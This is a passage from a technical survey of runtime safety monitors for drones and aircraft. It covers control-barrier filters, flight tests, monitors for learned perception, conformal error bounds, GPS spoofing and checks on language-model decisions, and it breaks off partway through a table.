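To apply the rule, the filter has to calculate how each command would change h. This is easy with a formula, but much harder when h comes from simulating a whole recovery manoeuvre, as in the backup-set method. The filter would have to work out how a small change in each state variable alters the entire simulated recovery. Singletary and colleagues avoid this calculation by blending the planner's command u_p with the backup manoeuvre's command u_b:

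u = (1 − λ) u_p + λ u_b, with λ = e^(−β × max(0, h_I))

Here h_I is the result of the simulated recovery, and β sets how close to the limit the backup manoeuvre takes effect. For the drone near the fence, h_I can be the distance left to the fence after a full stop. Suppose β is 0.2 per metre, the planner commands an acceleration of 3, and the backup manoeuvre brakes at 4. At 30 metres from the fence, λ is 0.03 and the drone accelerates at 2.8. At 20 metres, λ is 0.22 and the acceleration drops to 1.4. At 15 metres, λ is 0.61 and the drone brakes at 1.2, and at 12.5 metres it brakes fully.

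The blend is safe because the backup manoeuvre has full control at the boundary of the recoverable set, and it keeps the drone inside that set. However, blending also alters commands that were already safe. If the planner commands braking of 2 at 20 metres, the blended filter brakes at 2.4, whereas a quadratic program with α = 1 would leave the command unchanged.

### Flight tests on a modified F-16

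In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School to test a blended filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing flight software. Over five flights, a human pilot flew fourteen scenarios and deliberately tried to break the limits. As far as the researchers know, this was the first time anyone had flown a filter based on control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. They published the results in 2026.

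The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. The filter simulated it with a model that treated the aircraft as a point and ignored wind and changes in airspeed.

| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The load went over the limit by fractions of a g |
| Height between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then to descend through the floor | The aircraft stayed within the limits but bobbed up and down near them |
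| Edge of the permitted area | Flew straight at the edge, then rolled towards it for about 25 seconds | The filter turned the aircraft parallel to the edge and kept it there |
| Area, floor and load together | Tried repeatedly to break them for 10 minutes | The area and floor limits held, and the load again went slightly over |

Singletary and colleagues count all fourteen scenarios as successes. That is fair for the height and area limits but generous for the load limit, because the filter capped only the commanded load. The real aircraft overshot the command because its response was more complicated than the model's. They suggest adding a margin to the cap or using a better model.

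The blend caused the bobbing. As the pilot pushed against the limit, λ rose and fell, and control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup manoeuvre. Stronger blending would reduce this but would take more control away from the pilot. The filter intervened earlier than necessary near the floor, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests because no limit covered pitch or angle of attack. Singletary heads a company that develops safety technology from this research, so it would be valuable for an independent group to repeat the tests.

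Human pilots flew VISTA in these tests, although an AI pilot can also fly it. The results still apply partly to AI pilots, because the proof behind the filter places hardly any conditions on the commands it receives, and a skilled pilot trying to break a limit may well test the filter harder than a network that makes occasional mistakes. But a pilot understands why the filter is overriding a command and can adapt or disconnect the system, as one pilot did to end a test, whereas a network might repeat the same bad command indefinitely or reverse its commands many times a second. The flights therefore support the claim that a filter can enforce limits despite bad commands, even with a simple model, but they don't show that a learned controller could complete its mission while the filter is active. An earlier test, in which the same kind of filter stopped a quadrotor from over 100 kilometres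 per hour in front of a geofence, also used a human pilot.

### Filters around trained drone controllers

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, rewarding good results. Researchers often call a filter around such a controller a shield. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a run-time layer that includes both shields and switches, but the experimental evidence comes from smaller projects.

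Zhang and colleagues trained a controller to fly a quadrotor through clutter using images from a depth camera. They tested it in simulation with and without a filter. Each figure is the share of 400 flights that succeeded.

| Target speed | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.75% |
| 5 m/s | 94% | 100% |
| 7 m/s | 52.25% | 75% |
| 9 m/s | 37.25% | 47.5% |

The filter helped at every speed and acted in about 13% of control steps. But more than half of the flights at 9 metres per second still failed, even though the paper describes the filter as projecting commands onto a "provably safe set". One likely reason is that the published quadratic program doesn't limit acceleration, so it can return a command the motors can't carry out. The filter also uses only the nearest obstacle point in the local map it builds from the camera images.

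Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures at 3 metres per second partly to the filter. Commands are smaller at low speed, so a correction cancels more of the forward motion and the drone can get stuck. The filter can't be the only cause, because the controller also did worse at 3 than at 5 metres per second without it.

A real quadrotor then flew through four indoor courses, ten times at each of three speeds. It always succeeded in the two easier courses. At 7 metres per second, it succeeded in 90% and 80% of flights in the two harder ones. These are good results for fast flight in clutter, but the drone never flew without the filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

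Filters can sharply reduce violations, but they can also reduce performance. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in a simulated quadrotor tracking task, a filter cut the violation rate from 12.55% to 0.40%, while the average reward fell by 13%.

In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to fly through narrow mazes by imitating an expert controller. Their filter starts from a command known to be safe and moves towards the network's command in ten steps, staying inside the safe set at each one. It can stop after any step and still return a safe command, which is useful on a small computer. Before training, every unfiltered flight hit a wall. With the filter, none did, but none reached the goal. After training on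 10,000 examples, an unfiltered controller hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights. The filter prevented all these collisions but reduced the number of flights that reached the goal. The safety guarantee covers only calm air, and gusts pushed some flights out of the region that the filter was meant to keep them in.

Some of the filtered drones stopped. The network commanded each one to move forward, the filter reduced the command to zero, and the same thing happened at the next step because the drone hadn't moved. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that a filter can create such resting points, as well as endless loops, in a system that would otherwise have reached its goal. Hovering drains the battery, so the monitor should check for progress and start a return or a landing if the drone stays stuck.

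### Controllers that lean on the filter

If a filter corrects every mistake during training, the controller may never learn to avoid them. Yang and colleagues measured this with a simulated point that had to reach a goal among obstacles in two dimensions. They tested each controller in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success with the filter in use | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | Not reported | 51.4% |
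| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter, with a penalty for unsafe commands | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the controller trained with the filter alone did worse than one that had never had a filter. The penalty largely solved this problem by reducing the controller's reward whenever the filter had to correct it. Yang and colleagues then ran a humanoid robot without a filter, since filters work poorly when the robot's estimate of its own state is noisy. That may be reasonable for a robot on a test course, but a drone near a road would lose the limits that the filter enforces. The drone's operator should train its controller with the penalty and keep the filter on in flight.

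Findeisen and colleagues found more mixed results in their mazes. With 10,000 training examples, 102 of 108 flights reached the goal when the filter was part of training, compared with 60 when the researchers added it afterwards. With 20,000 examples, 90 flights reached the goal when the filter was part of training, compared with 102 when it was added afterwards. When the researchers bypassed the filter, a controller that had trained with it on the smaller set hit the wall in six flights, all at the same bend. Every controller is therefore worth testing in simulation with the filter off, to find out how much it depends on the filter.

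### When no command satisfies the rule

The drone near the fence could always obey its filter because h included its braking limit. Many filters use a simpler h, such as the distance alone. The rate of change of distance is −v, which doesn't contain the command u, so engineers extend the rule to the second rate of change. A typical version is

ḧ + 2ḣ + h ≥ 0, which gives u ≤ d − 2v

with distances in metres and times in seconds. If the planner holds a speed of 10 metres per second, this filter starts to brake 20 metres from the fence and never needs more than 3.7 metres per second squared. At 15 metres per second it starts at 30 metres, and at 24.2 metres it reaches the drone's limit of 4. The drone is then flying at 14.1 metres per second and needs 24.8 metres to stop, so it ends up 0.6 metres beyond the fence. Full braking from 30 metres would have saved it.

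*Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) found the same problem in numerical tests, where the filter had no valid command when too little acceleration was available. The filter also intervened more often and more strongly at higher speeds. Even an h that includes the braking limit can be too optimistic. In *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (2026), a filter that ignored the time a quadrotor needs to tilt failed in 15–25% of simulated flights in the two scenarios where tilt time mattered most. A version that accounted for tilt time completed every scenario, but only in simulation.

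Filters that model the drone's rotation can work on real hardware. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a quadrotor steered around obstacles in three flights, with a filter that ran 250 times a second. But external cameras measured its position, the obstacles' locations were known, and the controller was conventional.

Two limits can also conflict, so that no command satisfies both. Suppose the fence requires the drone to brake at 1 metre per second squared or more, while another drone is approaching from behind and the separation limit requires it to accelerate at 0.5 or more. The usual remedy is slack, which lets the filter break a limit subject to a penalty. The engineer can keep the fence strict and allow slack only on the separation limit, following the ranking from the hazard analysis. The drone then brakes at 1 metre per second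 squared, and separation is no longer guaranteed.

Such conflicts may be rare in open space. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (2026) simulated 1,152 quadrotor flights and found only one time step at which no command satisfied all the obstacle limits. But each map contained at most four obstacles, and a drone between a power line, a row of trees and a road has less room to move.

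### When the model is wrong

Suppose the filter is designed for braking of 4 metres per second squared, but a heavy load limits the drone to 3. At 10 metres per second, a switch that starts braking 12.5 metres from the fence will let the drone travel 4.2 metres past it. A filter with α = 1 starts to slow the drone at 22.5 metres. By the time it requires more braking than the drone can deliver, the drone has slowed to 6.4 metres per second, and it crosses the fence by only about 0.1 metres. A small α therefore gives some protection against model errors, but the filter still needs a margin based on the weakest braking.

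Another approach is to correct the filter's model of the drone during flight. *Neural Barriers* (2026) describes a filter for a 38-gram quadrotor in which a neural network learns the difference between predicted and actual motion from about the last minute of data. This could help the filter adjust to a new payload or a worn propeller, but a wrong correction could let unsafe commands through. Engineers therefore need a proven bound on the error that remains after the correction.

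A filter can be unreliable if its model is inaccurate. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters* also uses a model learned from data. Its method worked for the quadrotor but did not reliably hold a speed limit on two simulated legged robots whose motion the model captured badly.

### Learned barrier functions

The braking formula works for a straight fence, but nobody has an equally simple formula for a quadrotor that must tilt and turn among several obstacles, so researchers train neural networks to compute h. Bhave and Khound simulated a braking manoeuvre from many states, labelled a state unsafe if the drone would come too close to an obstacle, and trained a network on these labels. The network handles one obstacle at a time, so the drone can reuse it for every obstacle on a new map without retraining.

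Engineers still don't have to verify the planner, but they now have to verify this network. They need to show that:

- h is negative in every state that is too close to an obstacle
- in every state near the boundary, the motors can produce a command that satisfies the rule
- a single command can satisfy the rule for all obstacles at once
- the drone stays within the range of states that the checks covered.

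The network's inputs must also contain enough information to predict how h will change. Bhave and Khound demonstrate this with a simplified aircraft that moves in a vertical plane. It can brake with its motors when it approaches an obstacle from above, but from below it can only cut its thrust and let gravity slow it down. One network received the distance and speed but not the direction of the obstacle, so it couldn't distinguish these cases. In 65 runs that started below an obstacle, and in which braking alone would have prevented a collision, the aircraft hit the obstacle 16 times when it used this network and 5 times when it used one that received the direction.

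For the simplified aircraft, Bhave and Khound used software that tries to prove the rule for every state in a small region, and it succeeded in 97.2% of the regions they sampled. For the full quadrotor, they could check only individual states. The rule held in at least 99.9% of sampled states near the boundary, but in only 99.1% when the drone wasn't rotating, as in a hover. These percentages are low for a safety monitor, though high for a neural network. If a drone entered a random state 20 times a second, a failure rate of 0.1% would put it in a state where the rule fails every 50 seconds on average.

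In the simulated flights, the rule held at every state the quadrotor visited near the boundary. The drone still came closer to some obstacles than intended because it held each command for 0.05 seconds, and h could fall too far before the next one. Bhave and Khound therefore added a backup check that simulates braking before the drone carries out a command. With both the barrier and the check, none of 576 flights that started from rest collided. When the check was removed, 5 collided, and when the barrier was removed instead, 10 of 288 did. The check has no proof either, so the evidence for the combination is experimental.

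A learned barrier isn't always worth this effort. In the same study, a conventional barrier with the backup check was just as safe for the quadrotor, though it accepted only 27 of the fast approaches to an obstacle as safe. The learned barrier accepted 48, so it would restrict the drone less. For a simpler vehicle that can accelerate directly in any direction, the conventional barrier was the better choice.

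Verification is even harder when the barrier works from camera images, because engineers can't divide all possible images into small regions and check each one. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes such a filter and acknowledges that it has no formal safety guarantees because it relies on learned representations. The filter's corrections can also push the controller into situations unlike those it was trained on, where it may be unable to finish its task.

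## When the envelope depends on learned perception

The safety monitor checks each limit against the state estimate, which is its only information about the drone's position and surroundings. Suppose the inspection drone's manufacturer removes the laser scanner to save weight and uses a neural network to measure obstacle distances from camera images. The drone is approaching a wire 8 metres away at 3 metres per second, but the network fails to detect the wire, which hangs in front of dark trees. The nearest obstacle it detects is a pylon 40 metres away, so the monitor calculates d − 5 = 35 and leaves the planner in control. The drone hits the wire 2.7 seconds later, and its flight log records no violation of any of the eight limits.

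A larger margin would not have prevented this, because the monitor can only keep the drone away from obstacles in the state estimate. Keeping the laser scanner helps, but scanners can miss obstacles too. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they are 7 centimetres apart at 20 metres, and a 2-centimetre wire can lie between two of them. It is also hard to distinguish a person from a post in scanner data. Many drones will therefore depend on learned perception for some of their limits, and engineers need to know when they can trust it.

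### Checking the operating conditions

The simplest defence is to use the network only in the conditions for which its developers trained and tested it. The monitor needs a permitted range for each condition, a way to measure it that doesn't involve the network, and a response. The inspection drone's limits on wind and position quality already work this way, and its operator might add:

| Condition | How the drone measures it | Permitted range | Response |
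|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Light sensor, and the sun's height calculated from date and time | At least 1,000 lux, with the sun at least 15° above the horizon | Stop inspecting and return |
| Visibility | Whether a simple edge detector finds the next pylon, 150 m away | Pylon visible | Brake, then go back the way it came |
| Satellite reception | Number of satellites received | At least 8 | Brake and hand over to the pilot |

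In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested such a monitor at the German Aerospace Center. Their case is an air taxi that must not land while anyone is standing on the landing pad. A six-rotor drone stood in for the air taxi, and mannequins for people. The network was meant to work over one airfield, at heights of 20 to 50 metres and speeds of up to 10 metres per second, with the camera within 10 degrees of vertical. In six of the twelve flights, the team deliberately broke at least one of these limits.

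The flights produced 6,993 images. The researchers picked 587 at random and marked the 684 mannequins in them by hand.

| | All flights | Images within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of detections that were correct | 74% | 96% |
| Share of mannequins found | 51% | 87% |

Restricting the conditions helped a great deal, but the network still missed 13% of the mannequins. Some of these may have been mannequins that it detected but outlined too inaccurately to count. Torens and colleagues suggest that the aircraft could hover for a few seconds and examine many images before it lands. Three images would reduce the miss rate to about 0.2% only if misses in different images were independent, which is unlikely because a person standing in shadow will usually be in shadow in all three.

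Outside the permitted conditions, an image without detections does not mean the landing pad is empty. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component report "unknown" or a degraded status when its assumptions no longer hold. The air taxi should treat "unknown" as a reason not to land. In the German tests, the software displayed warnings to an operator but was not yet connected to the autopilot.

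The camera limit also affects recovery. A drone that brakes at 4 metres per second squared tilts by about 22 degrees, and a camera fixed to its body tilts with it. If the inspection drone's network had the same 10-degree limit, braking at more than about 1.7 metres per second squared would take the network outside its permitted conditions, and the recovery function couldn't rely on it to find obstacles while braking that hard.

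### Images unlike the training data

A drop of water on the lens can ruin an image even when light, wind and visibility are all within range. Engineers therefore also check whether each image resembles the training data, a check called out-of-distribution detection.

Torens and colleagues calculated four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They measured how each property was distributed in the training images and chose a cut-off beyond which there was too little data to trust the network. During flight, the monitor calculates the same properties and marks images beyond the cut-off as unfamiliar.

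Checking each property separately can miss unusual combinations. Bright images might normally contain many edges, for example, so a fairly bright image with few edges is suspicious even if both values are ordinary. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of properties of the new image, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ describes how much they vary, individually and together. Suppose brightness and edges have a correlation of 0.9. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 1.5. The distance rises to 6.7 if edges are instead 1.5 standard deviations below average.

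On the last flight, the researchers covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape to blur the images. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge value was at most 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in the others, so any cut-off between those values would have separated them without error. This is a good result, but it covers only one artificial fault. Torens and colleagues give no error rates for the monitor as a whole, and water drops, smoke or glare may be harder to detect than tape.

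Engineers can easily choose the rate of needless alarms. If the cut-off rejects the most unusual 1% of familiar images, a network that processes 15 images per second produces about nine alarms per minute in normal conditions. Separate 1% cut-offs for four properties could produce up to 36. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* describes a method that trains a neural network to score how much an input differs from the training data, then compares that score with the scores of known normal inputs. Engineers can again choose how many normal inputs to reject.

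They can't choose the rate of missed detections in the same way, because it depends on unfamiliar images that nobody has collected. Detecting unfamiliar images also isn't the same as detecting wrong answers. At 8 metres, a camera with a 60-degree view and a 1,280-pixel-wide image shows a 2-centimetre wire as a line about 3 pixels thick, which covers about 0.3% of the image if it runs all the way across. The network may miss the wire in an image whose brightness, saturation and entropy are all normal.

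### Adding an error bound to the margin

When the network finds the wire but misjudges its distance, the monitor can allow for the error in the obstacle margin. The margin formula already has a term for position error, but engineers can't work out a neural network's largest possible error from its design. They can instead use conformal prediction to calculate an error bound from a small sample of measured errors.

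Suppose the operator makes 19 calibration flights past wires whose exact positions are known, and records by how much the network overestimated the distance at its worst moment in each flight. Underestimates only make the drone brake early, so the operator can ignore them here. In order of size, the errors in metres are:

0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 2.2

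The bound is the k-th smallest error, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here n is the number of calibration flights and α is the accepted probability that the next flight exceeds the bound. For α = 10%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th error is 1.4 metres.

If the next flight is like the calibration flights, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked with theirs. In 18 of those places it is no larger than 1.4 metres, so the bound holds with a probability of at least 90%. The errors don't have to follow a normal distribution, and it doesn't matter how the network works.

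At 3 metres per second, the drone needs 2.9 metres to react and stop. Adding the 5-metre obstacle limit and the 1.4-metre error bound means it has to start braking when the network's estimate falls to 9.3 metres. For the bound to hold with 95% probability, it has to be the largest of the 19 errors, 2.2 metres, so braking has to start at 10.1 metres. A bound that fails on only one flight in 1,000 needs at least 999 calibration flights.

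The 90% is also an average over all the sets of calibration flights the operator might have made. With only 19 flights, there is about an 8% chance that the bound will hold on fewer than 80% of later flights.

The argument assumes that the calibration flights and the next flight are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A change in conditions breaks this assumption. If fog tripled every error, for example, the 1.4-metre bound would have held on only 5 of the 19 flights, and the calculation would give the operator no warning. The monitor therefore has to check that conditions still match those of the calibration flights. Engineers can also calculate separate bounds for different conditions, such as bright and dull light, but each condition then needs its own calibration flights. Zheng and colleagues also point to recent work on bounds that depend on the state of the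 system.

The network gives no distance estimate for a wire it misses. The operator should count each miss as an infinite error, because leaving misses out of the calibration would make the bound far too small. The network in the German tests missed 13% of the mannequins. If a network missed obstacles at that rate, a 90% bound calculated from a large sample of individual obstacles would be infinite, which is correct because no margin would be large enough.

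### Readings for which a classification can be proved

Some perception tasks are simple enough for a stronger guarantee. *Formal safety envelopes for provably accurate state classification by data-driven flight models* (Cruz-Camacho, Amer and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical model, built from wind-tunnel data, that detects when a prototype wing stalls, meaning that the airflow separates from the wing and the wing loses lift. The model's inputs come from piezoelectric sensors, which produce a voltage when the wing deforms. The paper defines the regions of sensor readings in which the model's classification can be formally proved safe.

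Two numbers define each region. One measures how well the model predicts the readings, and the other is the probability that the classification is right given those readings. An invented example shows why both are necessary. Suppose a sensor reads 2 on average in normal flight and 4 in a stall, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. A reading of 2.2 is typical of normal flight and about 600 times as likely there as in a stall, so the monitor can accept the classification. A reading of 3 is equally likely in both, so the monitor has no basis for choosing between them. At a reading of 8, the model gives a stall a probability of almost 1, but the reading is eight standard deviations above the stall average. A broken sensor is a better explanation, so the monitor should reject the classification.

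Cruz-Camacho and colleagues wrote the definitions in Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and used it to generate verified monitors. The proof still depends on the statistical model, so it would not hold if ice or damage had changed the wing's behaviour. The approach also suits a few sensor signals much better than a camera image with over a million pixels.

When the input is an image, engineers can start from the vehicle's motion instead of describing every image for which the network is right. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* does this for a taxiing aircraft steered by a neural network. It derives assumptions about the network's behaviour that are enough to guarantee safety and that a monitor can check during operation.

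### The taxiing experiments

Much of the early work on monitoring learned perception used a taxiing aircraft. A neural network called TaxiNet uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway centreline, and a conventional controller steers using these estimates. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

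*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), from Collins Aerospace, describes a demonstration with several monitors that estimate the aircraft's position without the network. The preferred monitor uses satellite velocity data. If satellite data are missing or less accurate, the system uses a conventional program that detects the painted centreline. If neither is available, it adds up measured accelerations from the last good position. The system lets the aircraft continue, slows it or stops it, depending on the predicted distance from the centreline. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates.

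To provoke errors, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe in both cases. Cofer gives no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliable it is.

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, measured error rates for a different kind of monitor in a flight simulator. This monitor calculates the probability that the aircraft is more than 2 metres from the centreline, using the camera image, the network's estimates and a check for unusual images. It can also predict this probability about 2 seconds ahead. If the probability reaches 30%, the monitor no longer classifies the taxiing as safe. The researchers chose this threshold to balance the risk of leaving the runway against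 stopping too often.

They tested it with two versions of the network. In the table, an unsafe position is one more than 2 metres from the centreline.

| Network and test conditions | Unsafe positions missed by the network | Unsafe positions missed by the monitor | Safe positions the monitor called unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network, clear, 07:30 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| First network, clear, 10:15 | 13% | 0% | 0% |
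| First network, overcast, 07:30 | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Second network, overcast, 12:15 | 99% | 1% | 20% |
| Second network, clear, 11:45 | 80% | 20% | 2% |

Under the overcast sky at 12:15, the second network almost always estimated that the aircraft was within 2 metres when it was further away. A monitor that relied on this estimate would have missed 99% of the unsafe positions. The new monitor missed 1%, but flagged a fifth of the safe positions as unsafe. In clear weather at 11:45, the new monitor still missed a fifth of the unsafe positions, which is too many for a safety monitor.

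This monitor also depends on learning. It interprets the image with 280 decision trees trained on simulated images, and it uses the network's own estimates as inputs.

*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2019), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, uses a statistical model to predict the network's error for each image. In the conditions used to build the model, 91% of the errors fell within two standard deviations of the prediction, compared with about 95% for a normal distribution. The model's uncertainty increased in fog or evening light, so a monitor could treat high uncertainty as a warning. But uncertainty was also high for about the first 350 images of one run in clear noon light, a condition the network had been trained on. The researchers suspect that they used too few samples from those conditions to build the model.

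Other studies examined different guards and faults. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) compares the taxiing system with and without a guard that aborts after a set number of failed checks in a row, and calculates the probabilities of an abort and an error. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, also covers run-time monitoring for this task. Torens and colleagues report that He and Schumann's system sets fixed bounds on conditions such as the time of day, blur and dirt, and can switch to another network or a conventional controller. In *SAVER* (2024), a simulated aircraft started 5 metres from the centreline and taxied 100 metres with random noise in its camera images. Its probability of getting within 1 metre of the centreline was below 90%. Noisy images can therefore cause an aircraft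 to break a position limit even when its controller works as designed.

### A monitor that uses learned outputs

The usual rule is that a monitor must not depend on the component it monitors. In the NASA drone flight tests that Ancel (2024) describes, for example, run-time assurance operated independently of the unassured autopilot. *Synergistic Simplex* proposes an exception, because a monitor that can use only simple, verified information may stop a vehicle far more often than necessary.

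The design builds on an earlier one, Perception Simplex, in which a conventional laser-based detector looks for obstacles that a car's neural network has missed. The detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the detection program. If k were 0.02 and b 0.1 metres, the detector would find every obstacle at least half a metre high within 20 metres. The car then has to drive slowly enough to stop within 20 metres. A drone would need a different formula for wires, which don't stand on the ground.

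The detector has no lane information, so Perception Simplex may brake to a halt for a car parked safely in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* adds lane boundaries from the neural network. The monitor still brakes for an obstacle in the autonomous car's own lane, but for one in the next lane it only releases the accelerator.

The paper allows this only if the lane detector and the learned obstacle detector are independent, meaning neither uses the other's output, directly or through other components. The monitor may not use anything that feeds into the learned obstacle detector, such as a learned image-cleaning step, because one fault there could cause errors in both the detector and the monitor. The monitor also may not use outputs that depend on the obstacle detector, because this would create a loop the proof doesn't cover.

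The proof tracks how a fault in one part can spread to the car's driving decisions. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane-detection fault causes a dangerous decision, f₂ the same probability for an obstacle-detection fault, and f₃ the probability that a lane-detection fault misleads the monitor. The last column uses the invented values f₁ = 0.3, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5.

| Design | Danger if only obstacle detection fails | Danger if both fail | Example with both failing |
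|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | f₂ | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 86% |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | f₁ | 30% |
| *Synergistic Simplex* | 0 | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 58% |

The monitor still catches every obstacle-detection fault as long as lane detection is correct, the sensors and brakes work, and obstacles are stationary or moving away.

If both detectors fail, the new design is more dangerous than Perception Simplex. The paper calls the increase marginal and notes that neither design guarantees safety in this case, but with the values in the table, the risk almost doubles. The paper also defines independence in terms of data flow, and low sun can blind two detectors that exchange no data. The proof remains valid, but both detectors will fail together, leaving the car unprotected, more often than one would expect from their separate failure rates.

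The researchers tested the design in a driving simulator by replaying commands recorded on an empty road, so that the car ignored any obstacle. They ran each design ten times in each situation.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | Collided every time | Completed 10 of 10 routes |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped safely every time | Completed 1 of 10 routes |
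| *Synergistic Simplex* | Stopped safely every time | Completed 7 of 10 routes |

Completed routes rose from one to seven, a large improvement, and no car hit the obstacle in the next lane. But the tests assumed correct lane detection, so they didn't measure the added risk when lane detection is wrong.

The monitor also sends information back to the planner. When it rejects a command, it sends the planner the obstacle that is in the way, and the planner can generate one more command. If that command also fails the check, the monitor brakes. Sending information in this direction is much easier to justify, because the monitor checks the second command as strictly as the first. In a second simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 routes with this design.

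The inspection drone can use a learned output more cautiously. If it has both a laser scanner and a wire-detecting network, the monitor can use the shorter of their two distances. The network can then make the drone brake earlier than the scanner alone would, but never later, so a missed wire leaves the drone no worse off. False detections will cause needless stops, and engineers must make sure that these detections can't block the drone's way out during a recovery. *Synergistic Simplex* needs its independence condition because it uses the network to relax a limit, which taking the shorter distance never does.

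### When the position itself is false

Satellite navigation can mislead a monitor even when no neural network is involved. A jammer drowns out the satellite signals with noise, and the receiver usually reports that it has lost its position. A spoofer transmits imitation signals that make the receiver report a false position as if it were valid.

Suppose the inspection drone is holding position 8 metres from the power line, on the road side. A spoofer shifts the reported position towards the line by half a metre per second. The flight controller corrects for this apparent drift by moving the drone towards the road. After 64 seconds the drone reaches the edge of the road, 40 metres from the line, while the monitor still registers 8 metres. The drone's two receivers agree throughout because both receive the same false signals.

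Inertial sensors can expose a sudden jump in position, but not a slow drift like this. If an accelerometer has a constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared, the calculated position is wrong by 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and by 90 metres after a minute. This growing error also limits how long inertial sensors can replace a jammed receiver.

| Limit | During jamming | During spoofing |
|---|---|---|
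| Area | Enforceable for a few seconds with inertial sensors | Not enforceable |
| Height | Enforceable with the laser altimeter | Enforceable with the laser altimeter |
| Speed | Enforceable for a few seconds with inertial sensors | Not reliably enforceable |
| Obstacle distance | Enforceable with the laser scanner | Enforceable with the laser scanner |
| Battery reserve | Charge known, distance home uncertain | Charge known, distance home possibly false |
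| Wind | Rough estimate from tilt and inertial sensors | Rough estimate, possibly distorted |
| Radio link | Enforceable, though the jammer may block the link too | Enforceable |
| Position quality | Loss of position detected | Not enforceable, because both receivers agree |

The sensor used to check each limit therefore matters as much as the limit's value. The German air-taxi monitor calculated height from the satellite position and a terrain map, so a spoofer could have defeated its height limit as well as its geofence. A laser altimeter avoids this because it measures height directly.

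The inspection drone can check its position against the power line. Its laser scanner can measure the distance to the wires and pylons, and the monitor can compare this with the distance on the map. In the example, the two distances differ by 3 metres after 6 seconds, when the drone is still 29 metres from the road. The monitor can then stop using the satellites and enforce the area limit with the scanner alone, as long as the line remains in range.

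The recovery function has to change too, because the drone can't return to its take-off point if it can no longer determine the direction. It can use the scanner to hold its distance from the line while the pilot takes over, or use the altimeter to descend. If the scanner loses the line during the 20-second descent, the drone may drift, and at 1 metre per second it would move 20 metres. It therefore has to begin its descent no more than 20 metres from the line to be sure of landing short of the road.

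## Checking the decisions of language and vision-language models

Even with an exact position fix, a drone can search the wrong place. Suppose a drone is helping to look for a hiker who has been missing for an hour. Its camera picks up a glove beside a stream, and a language model sends the drone to search a wood on the far bank. The stream is deep and fast, so the hiker is unlikely to have crossed it. The drone stays within all its physical limits, but it spends 20 minutes over the wood while nobody checks the trail on the near side.

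An engineer could add a limit that forbids flights over the wood, but only by knowing in advance that searching there would be a mistake. Whether it would be depends on where and when the hiker was last seen and what the drones have found since.

### The five parts of a cognition envelope

To check such decisions, Alarcón Granadeno, Bernal Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded AI Reasoning in Autonomous UAS Operations*, define a cognition envelope with five parts:

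| Part | Meaning | For the missing hiker |
|---|---|---|
| Decision, d | What the language model proposes | Search the wood on the far bank |
| Evidence, e | What the system knows that bears on the decision | Last known position, time since then, terrain |
| External model, M | A separate program that compares the decision with the evidence | A map of where the hiker could be |
| Acceptability signal, s = M(d, e) | The result of that comparison | How likely the wood is compared with other areas |
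| Gate, G | The rule that turns the signal into an action | Approve the search, ask a person or reject it |

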